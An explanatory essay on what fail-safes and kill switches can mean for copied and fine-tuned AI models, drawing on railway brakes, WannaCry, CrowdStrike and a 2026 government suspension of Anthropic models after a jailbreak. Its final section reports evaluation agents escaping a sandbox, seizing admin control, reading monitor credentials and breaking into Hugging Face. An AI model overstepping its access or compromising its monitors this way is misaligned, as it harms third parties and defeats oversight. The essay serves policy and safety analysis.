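# What a Fail-Safe Can Mean for AI Models That Are Copied, Fine-Tuned and Widely Distributed

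## What a fail-safe is, and what copying changes

A fail-safe is a design that automatically brings a system to a harmless state when a part, a signal or an operator fails. Engineers developed the idea for machines that can kill people when they break, such as trains, lifts and nuclear reactors. They call the harmless state the safe state, which for a train is standing still. Lawmakers and researchers now ask for something similar in artificial intelligence, and they tend to use the terms "fail-safe", "kill switch" and "shutdown capability" interchangeably.

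An AI model is a file, and whoever holds it can copy it, alter it and run it on a computer its maker can't access. This makes a fail-safe an odd thing to ask for. Whether a model can fail safe depends on what made older fail-safe devices work. Two of them, the railway air brake and the safety catch on a lift, are simple enough to follow part by part.

### Two machines that stop themselves

George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, was not fail-safe. A pump on the locomotive compressed air into a tank. To stop the train, the driver let the air into a pipe that ran the length of the train, and under each carriage a piston pressed blocks against the wheels. According to *Stopping the Train*, a 1935 article in the magazine Railway Wonders of the World, the brake was slow, gripped the front carriages well before the rear ones, and failed completely if the train broke in two, because the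 air escaped through the torn hoses.

In 1872 Westinghouse turned the arrangement round, so that pressure held the brakes off. He gave each carriage its own small reservoir of compressed air and a triple valve, a device in which a piston sits between the air in the train pipe and the air in the reservoir. It works in a cycle:

1. While the train runs, the driver keeps the pipe full. Pipe pressure pushes the piston to one end of its chamber, where it leaves the brake cylinder open to the atmosphere. Springs hold the blocks off the wheels, and a small groove lets air past the piston until the reservoir is as full as the pipe.
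2. To brake, the driver lets some air out of the pipe. The reservoir now has the higher pressure and pushes the piston back. That movement shuts the outlet to the atmosphere and opens a passage from the reservoir to the brake cylinder, so the blocks press on the wheels.
3. To release the brakes, the driver refills the pipe, and the piston returns to where it started.

If a coupling snaps and the hoses tear, the pipe empties at once and every triple valve on the train applies its brake at full force. Both halves stop using air stored in each carriage, without anyone having to notice the break first. Railways around the world have almost universally adopted the triple valve, according to *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a page by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

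A lift's safety catch uses tension the way the train uses pressure. Elisha Otis showed one at the New York Crystal Palace in 1854, as Gray recounts in *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*. Otis's patent, *Improvement in hoisting apparatus* (1861), explains the parts. The platform slides between two uprights, each with a toothed rack on its inner side, and carries hinged catches (pawls) that springs push towards the teeth. The hoisting rope pulls on a bar connected to the pawls, which keeps them clear of the teeth while the rope is taut. If the rope breaks, the springs push the pawls into the racks. The teeth point upward like hooks, so the load draws the uprights together and makes the catch lock harder.

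Neither device was infallible. Seventeen days after the date on Otis's patent, workers at a New York factory loaded one of his lifts on the fifth floor. Someone had just replaced the rope without fastening it properly, and it came loose. The catch engaged only at the second floor, and the shock killed a man. Otis reported that the frame had warped so that the spring could not act. He added, in a statement that Gray quotes, that safety depended partly on "reasonable care and usage by the operator, over whom I can have no control". In 1865 his son Charles patented a brake triggered instead by a governor, which spins as the car moves and applies the brake above a set speed. Excessive speed is a much more direct sign of danger than a slack rope, which only suggests that a lift may be falling.

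A fail-safe covers the failures that trigger it, but other parts of the same machine may work the opposite way. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters putting out a fire on the locomotive switched off its engine. The locomotive's own brakes worked on the older principle, with air pressure holding them *on*, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014) describes how that air leaked away. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimated that the train began to roll about 59 minutes after the crews left. It derailed in the town centre at 65 mph and killed 47 people. The automatic brake did not stop the train because a slow leak does not trip the valves as a burst hose does.

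### Fail-secure, fail-operational and the kill switch

In a power cut, the lock on a fire exit should open so that people can get out, but the lock on a vault should stay shut. Engineers call the vault's behaviour fail-secure, meaning that when something breaks, access and contents stay protected, even if someone needs to get through. The aims of letting people out and protecting what is inside can conflict on a single door.

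An aircraft in flight can't stop safely the way a train can, so designers make systems such as its engines and flight computers fail-operational. They duplicate the parts so that if one fails, the aircraft can keep flying until it lands. For instance, three computers might do the same calculation, with logic that discards a result that disagrees with the other two.

A kill switch lets a person or an authority deliberately stop a system. Someone has to notice the problem, decide to act, and get the command through. On most trains, the passengers' alarm chain is a kill switch that opens a valve on the brake pipe, so it works by triggering the fail-safe. But having a kill switch doesn't make a system fail-safe, and a good deal of confusion in AI policy comes from treating a promise of one as a promise of the other.

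The brake and the catch both depend on four conditions that their inventors hardly needed to state. Everyone knows what the safe state is. The failure itself triggers the response, through lost pressure or lost tension. The device guards one physical object and travels with it. And the operator cannot easily remove the device and carry on as before. This last condition is not absolute, because Westinghouse's equipment includes taps that let a crew cut out a defective triple valve and run on the others. Still, a railway knows where its carriages are and can inspect them.

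### What a model is, and which conditions it breaks

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training sets. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can then run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference.

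Developers choose how much of this to release. A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or its partners, and users send requests over a network. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale with several steps between full secrecy and full openness. OpenAI's GPT-5 was hosted, although users could adapt it to their own needs. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were open-weight.

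People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. The result is called a derivative. The term also covers models made by merging two others or by compressing one to fit a smaller machine.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet at inference, even before a model is copied. A model that is not running does nothing, so "off" is probably a good safe state for a chatbot. For a model that helps to run a hospital ward, switching off may itself be dangerous. Switching a model off also doesn't recall anything it has already written. The trigger is the harder problem. When a model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the computer does the same kind of arithmetic as when it explains how to bake bread, so there is no fault to trigger a fail-safe. A person or a separate runtime monitor has to judge the text. A runtime monitor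 is software that watches inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Bengio and colleagues consider such monitors versatile and often effective, but imperfect against people who try to defeat them.

As long as nobody steals its weights, a hosted model still more or less meets the other two conditions. It may run on thousands of servers, but one organisation controls them, so users cannot remove its filters. The operator can also build a true fail-safe by making the service refuse every request whenever the monitor stops responding.

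Once a developer releases a model's weights, a fail-safe no longer has a single object to act on, because each download is a complete model. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can roll back all existing copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Fine-tuning breaks the condition that the operator cannot remove the part. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are separate programs, which anyone who downloads the model can simply leave out. Others are habits of refusal trained into the weights, which further training can remove. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort that removal takes. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, but they worry about the determined minority.

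Derivatives raise a problem that railways don't have, which is deciding what counts as the same object. If an order covers a model, does it also cover a merger of that model with another? Researchers can put identifying patterns into weights and are working on ways to infer a model's ancestry, but making marks that survive modification remains an unsolved problem. A fail-safe for AI models therefore needs a figure for its reach, the share of existing copies and derivatives on which it would act, which nobody had to calculate for a lift.

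### WannaCry: an off switch that its holders could edit

Software that strangers copy and run is much older than AI models, and one notorious example, WannaCry, had a working off switch. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer unaided, and it carried ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It broke out on 12 May 2017. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's later study for the security company Sophos, reports that it reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. On each new machine, the program first tried to contact a web domain with a long, meaningless name. It quit if the connection succeeded and otherwise went ahead with the attack.

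Nobody owned the domain until Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered it that afternoon. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), his account under his blogging name, presents this as routine. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to track infections. For a while he didn't know what effect the registration had. An employee told him that it had set off the encryption, while another researcher was tweeting the opposite. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice on a test machine, where it encrypted his files only when he blocked its connection to the domain.

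It is still unclear why the check existed. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) gives two possible reasons. The worm's makers may have wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand, or they may have been trying to hide it from analysts. Analysts' isolated test machines often answer every web request, even one to a domain that does not exist, so a reply would reveal that the worm was running in a test. MalwareTech and Mackenzie both favour the second explanation. If they are right, the best-known kill switch in software was an accident, and the worm's makers never controlled it.

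The domain check was also backwards as a fail-safe, because the worm would attack from any machine that could not reach the domain. If the server behind the domain had gone down, the worm would have attacked everywhere. Hutchins reports that his servers came dangerously close to their maximum load that afternoon.

Then people changed the file. By 14 May researchers at Kaspersky, another security company, had found a version with no kill switch. On 15 May Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the firm had registered a different domain, which a new sample checked instead of the original. In the last three months of 2018 Sophos logged 5.1 million detections of WannaCry, involving 12,481 different files. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of the detections, and every one of them bypassed the check. Whoever made the changes had edited the finished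 program directly, apparently without needing the source code, in some cases with a two-byte instruction that jumps over the check.

These figures make the switch look less effective than it was. Sophos counted attempts to spread, so it missed copies whose check still worked, because those quit before spreading. Jamie Hankins, who had registered the domain with Hutchins, said the switch had prevented about 60 million detonations in June 2019 alone. Many of those were presumably repeat events on the same machines, but the switch was still stopping unedited copies two years on. It could not stop the edited copies, which were the ones spreading. Luckily, the archive containing the ransomware was corrupt in all 2,725 files, so they spread without encrypting anything.

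### CrowdStrike: a line to every machine

One way to keep copies within reach is to maintain a permanent connection to each of them. The security company CrowdStrike has such a connection to its customers' Windows computers through the Falcon sensor, a program that looks for attacks and receives regular updates from the company. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that contained an undetected error. Computers crashed and restarted repeatedly, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, which was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to organisations that run critical services.

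The error affected machines that had a recent version of the sensor, were online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, and received the update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The repair took much longer. The fix was to start a machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the sensors back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That amounts to a full recovery, since the number varies by about 1% from week to week anyway.

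A remote stop for AI models would need a channel that reaches every copy, and that channel could also stop every copy by mistake or at an intruder's command. A channel that can carry only the word "stop" leaves less room for error than CrowdStrike's, which carried complicated content, but a false stop sent to a hospital would still do most of the harm. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was sending out its faulty update escaped it, and an offline copy of a model would escape a genuine stop order in the same way.

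### The arithmetic of a thousand holders

Suppose that 1,000 people hold copies of a model, that a government orders all of them to stop using it, and that each obeys with probability 0.999. This is better compliance than most laws can count on. The chance that all 1,000 obey is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one copy keeps running is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

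or about 63%. With 10,000 holders it is above 99.99%. To bring it down to 1% with 1,000 holders, each would have to obey with a probability of about 0.99999, which means one refusal in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the holders act independently. If they don't, the risk can be lower. For example, if all 1,000 rent their computers from one cloud company that carries out the order for them, either every copy stops or none does, and the chance that any copy survives falls to 0.1%.

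The calculation also assumes that all holders are equally likely to obey. If they differ, a copy is more likely to survive, even when the average is the same. For example, if 999 holders always obey and one never does, the average is still 0.999, but a copy is certain to survive. This is probably more realistic for a model that anyone can download, because someone who wants it for a crime will also ignore the order.

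How much a surviving copy matters depends on the harm. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which several companies could not rule out when they tested new models in 2025, one copy in the wrong hands is enough. One copy is also enough to undo a recall, since its holder can upload the file again. The damage from fraud, scams and non-consensual sexual images grows with the number of people misusing the model, so removing most copies helps even if some survive. When sites for sharing code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, take a model down, many casual misusers face what Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier, though determined ones find another copy. But stopping 90% of copies prevents much less than 90% of the harm if the worst offenders hold the other 10%.

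### Four questions to ask of any fail-safe

The machines and the software cases suggest four questions to put to any proposal for making a model fail safe.

1. Who holds the switch? On a train the driver, the guard and any passenger can work the brake. WannaCry's switch belonged to whoever registered a domain name first.
2. Which copies does it reach? The answer has to include derivatives and machines that are offline, and it may well change after release.
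3. What happens when the signal is lost? The air brake stops the train and WannaCry carried on. Proposals for chips that need a regularly renewed licence try to give the air brake's answer.
4. Can the holder of a copy remove it? If so, one needs to know how much skill, time and money this takes. Two bytes is a low price.

The answers help distinguish legal requirements that can be met from those that cannot. A requirement is a satisfiable demand if the party it names could carry it out on every copy it covers, using means that exist now. An order that a developer must be able to shut down a model on its own servers is satisfiable. An order that the developer must be able to shut down every copy of a model it has already released for download is not, regardless of effort or expense. The drafter of a shutdown bill can make it satisfiable by covering only the copies that the developer controls,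 but the bill then leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop.

Signalling means showing concern or resolve through a requirement, as distinct from changing what happens to the copies it is meant to address. Most laws do some of both, and signalling can be useful. Even if nobody can meet a requirement today, developers deciding whether to release a model's weights may take it as a warning that stricter rules are coming. The requirement may also attract funding for research on tamper resistance, or put a government on record in a way that its critics can use later.

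People may mistake the signal for protection and relax. The news in May 2017 that someone had found WannaCry's kill switch was true, but it could easily have had that effect. In the post announcing it, MalwareTech warned that the attackers could delete the check and try again, and told readers to patch their computers.

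## A hosted model switched off by government order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A kill switch should work best on a hosted model, because a few companies control every copy. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to withhold its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreigners. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same evening, and most users waited until July to get Fable 5 back.

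### From release to recall

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems used as runtime monitors to block requests or answers that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive computer security work.

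Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter, and its account appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff.

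The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It posted the news on its status page at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

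On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How a provider turns off a model

A customer's program uses a hosted model by sending a request over the internet with the model's name and a key that identifies the account. The provider's servers check that the account may use that model, pass the text to the machines that hold the weights, and send back the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the weights or the source code. The provider can therefore cut off one customer by revoking a key, or all of them by refusing requests for that model, without changing anything on the customers'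 computers.

Some customers reach the model through another company. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 through its own Bedrock service and a version of Anthropic's platform, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also carried it. Anthropic needed these partners to act too, so it wrote to AWS that evening. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through the three cloud providers as quickly as possible. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the older Claude models available.

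If Anthropic and the three cloud companies were each as likely to obey as each of the thousand holders in the earlier calculation, the chance that all four obeyed would be 99.6%. The true figure is probably higher, because all four are large businesses that the US government can easily find and fine.

This was purely a kill switch, and it depended on people at every step. Amazon's researchers had to notice a problem, officials had to decide it was serious, and Anthropic had to read the letter and comply. If the letter had gone astray, both models would have kept running.

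The shutdown was also broader than the order required. Lutnick had barred only foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough on a Friday evening, so it shut down both models for everyone. A provider can cut off a particular group only if its records show which customers belong to it. The exemption of 26 June was easier to apply because Lutnick attached a list of organisations, which a company can presumably match against its accounts.

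### What the order left running

Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back a day after the controls ended because the weights had stayed on the servers. A reversible shutdown is valuable when the order may prove mistaken. But switching off access does nothing about the theft of weights or the answers users had collected since 9 June.

Other companies' models also stayed available. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, notes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban, and that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 days later. He doesn't claim that either model equals Mythos.

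Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which covers only what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The company also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, the order did block access to a rare capability, although the reported jailbreak had not exposed it.

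Krikorian concludes that an export control can provide "friction and time", which he thinks have some value but are not the same as safety. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue that US export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading. The controls may even shorten the delay they create. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* says that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives.

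The usefulness of the time gained by the shutdown depends on what people do with it. Anthropic used part of it to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could presumably have done this with Fable 5 still running, so the shutdown added protection only if the jailbreak was dangerous in the meantime. The two sides disagreed about whether it was.

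### Why "off" was not harmless

Security specialists objected almost at once. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports their argument that the order took the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders, unlike attackers, have to follow policy. Losing the models also set back the cyber capabilities of allied countries, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

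It is hard to tell how much damage the shutdown did. Krikorian reports that Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox with the help of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in 281 open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97 (about 6%). Krikorian himself identifies the capacity to sort and repair bugs as the scarce resource. A pause of less than three weeks in finding new bugs may therefore have done these projects little harm. A defender in the middle of an attack, or one who relied on the model to write repairs, would have been harmed more.

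The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have fixed the jailbreak. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers the government needed. Lutnick exempted those employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5.

The think tank CEPA points out that there was no warning or transition period. The lack of warning matters more for Fable 5 than for a simple chatbot, because AWS advertised it for long, unsupervised tasks. If access ends halfway through such a task, the customer may be left with a half-rewritten program. A few hours' notice would have let customers finish or pause their work, but would also have given an attacker a few more hours.

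### What falling back to an older model takes

Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, remained available throughout. It was the nearest thing Fable 5 customers had to an aircraft's duplicate parts, but someone has to arrange the switch to it in advance.

Anthropic does offer an automatic version. When a classifier declines a request to Fable 5, the server can pass the request to another model within the same call. Only a classifier's refusal triggers this, according to *Refusals and fallback* in Anthropic's technical documentation. The server returns overload and server errors to the customer unchanged. A customer who relied on this feature alone would probably have received only errors from a suspended model.

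Customers therefore need their own trigger for switching models. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* warns against waiting and retrying, the usual response to an outage. A program should instead recognise that the model is unavailable, send the work to Opus 4.8 and record which model answered. Without that record, the customer can't tell later whether a drop in quality came from the change of model. The developer who wrote the article, under the name tokenmixai, works for a company that sells this kind of routing.

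The older model also has to be able to handle the requests. Anthropic's server rejects a request if it uses a feature that the named fallback model lacks. Each model has its own limit on how many requests a customer may send, and Anthropic advises customers to set the older model's limit high enough for the refusals they expect. In a shutdown, all requests from all customers move to the older model at once, although the machines that had been running Fable 5 would presumably be available to run it. A conversation that changes models partway through loses some of its contents, such as the first model's reasoning and any unfinished calls to the customer's own tools.

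Even a well-prepared switch to Opus 4.8 might not be enough, because it may not be able to do what the customer bought Fable 5 for. Mythos 5 had no public equivalent. The fallback also has to be a model that the order doesn't cover. Lutnick named only two models, but if he had named all of Anthropic's, customers would have lost Opus 4.8 too. A hospital or bank that can't do without a model would need a second supplier, and would have to test that supplier's model before an emergency.

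The settlement between Anthropic and the government relied on a small fallback of this kind. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but everyone can still use Fable 5 for other requests, and no official has to decide anything. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

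### The government's reasons and the missing rules

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and imposed the control only when Anthropic refused. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that the White House was also worried about China's access to Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel but accepts, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that what is publicly known of the models' offensive abilities gives some basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use them.

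Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In its account of 30 June, the company also mentioned the exploit code.

Anthropic's and Sacks's accounts are compatible on the main points, though Krikorian writes that they can't both be true. A company that thinks a jailbreak is trivial may well refuse to withdraw a product over it, and an official who thinks it is grave will see that refusal as reckless. Anthropic and Sacks disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed scale for measuring severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes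 an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others can find it.

The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters are fairly common for sales of chips to China, but considers the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

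The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets a rival copy the model's abilities, access begins to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also recover source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs.

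The shutdown was easy because the weights stayed on the provider's servers, but that also makes its legal basis doubtful. Releasing a model for download transfers the technology itself, so "export" describes it well, but a government letter cannot recall the copies.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. He found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. He was mainly concerned that the government had shown it could switch off a leading model without any settled standard for when it should. He argued that if the government wants this power, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic largely agrees, and supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act of 2026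 would create a federal shutdown power.

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days before the letter. Nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a phrase quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), including what evidence he had relied on, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the control and who would decide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

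In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). By early August the administration had reportedly finished a voluntary framework for advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers therefore still had no public standard to check a new model against before release.

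## Monitors that watch a running model: the Hugging Face breach and guard models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in one evening because the government had told it to. A kill switch is useful only once a person or a monitor detects a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI had complete control over two of its models but took nine days to discover that they had broken into another company's systems.

### The breach at Hugging Face

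OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to its technical report on the incident, it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Two models took part in the breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with full safeguards. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. Both worked as agents, meaning they took long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure their full capabilities.

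The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold solutions. They ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Thousands of developers download files from Hugging Face, so tampering could have spread widely, but the company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI still considered the breach the most severe activity of this kind by its models (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*).

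OpenAI gives the following dates for what it noticed and what it stopped:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and some forbidden internet access | No stop reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
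| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | The service, which OpenAI rebuilt; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC | ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | All new ExploitGym runs, and most of the test environment's outside connections |
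| 23 July | | All known work with the prototype's family of models; OpenAI locked down the weights |
| 25 July | | All training and inference on the prototype and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found one more saved version from the same family | That version |

### Noticing is not the same as stopping

The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and responders traced it to the right evaluation. On-call staff then decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. That decision looks terrible now, but a test of hacking is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. The people handling the outage on 5 July also didn't understand the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. All three security alerts came on a weekend, the last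 just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco.

On that Sunday, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. During that time, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. A monitor is much less trustworthy if the system it watches can log in to it. Three minutes before staff began shutting down the runs, an agent finally solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way.

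Even then OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had obtained. Hugging Face said it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

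OpenAI owned the computers and had its whole company working on the response, yet its search for copies didn't find the last saved version until ten days after the alert. The earlier calculation about a thousand holders depends on someone knowing who holds the copies, but here OpenAI was the only holder and still missed a copy.

In June the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule it has since adopted for the most severe alerts. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. This is still a kill switch, since a person has to answer the page. But OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. That would be a real fail-safe, because silence would cause the stop, as lost pressure does on a train. A test is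 a good place to try this, because a false stop wastes only some computing time and a morning's work for a few people.

OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitors, which use a second model to check the reasoning an agent writes as it works. Before July these covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour while investigating the incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if the recipient had stopped the run, and the alert of 27 June came far earlier than this page would have.

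Other developers also run models without their usual safeguards. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies often have not deployed safeguards internally. Some of this is reasonable, because developers can't measure a model's full abilities while a filter blocks its answers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of evaluations. But running models this way means the strongest ones may have the fewest monitors during the weeks when their developers know least about them. In August, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, that fell short of its new security standards, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*. Two members of the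 House cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but the bill has an exemption for testing.

### What five companies have published

Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI companies on their published containment plans. It looked for what each company would cut off if a model began to act against it, and when the company would take the model fully offline. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps, according to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan. The low marks surprised Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and had expected companies to say more about handling a real escape.

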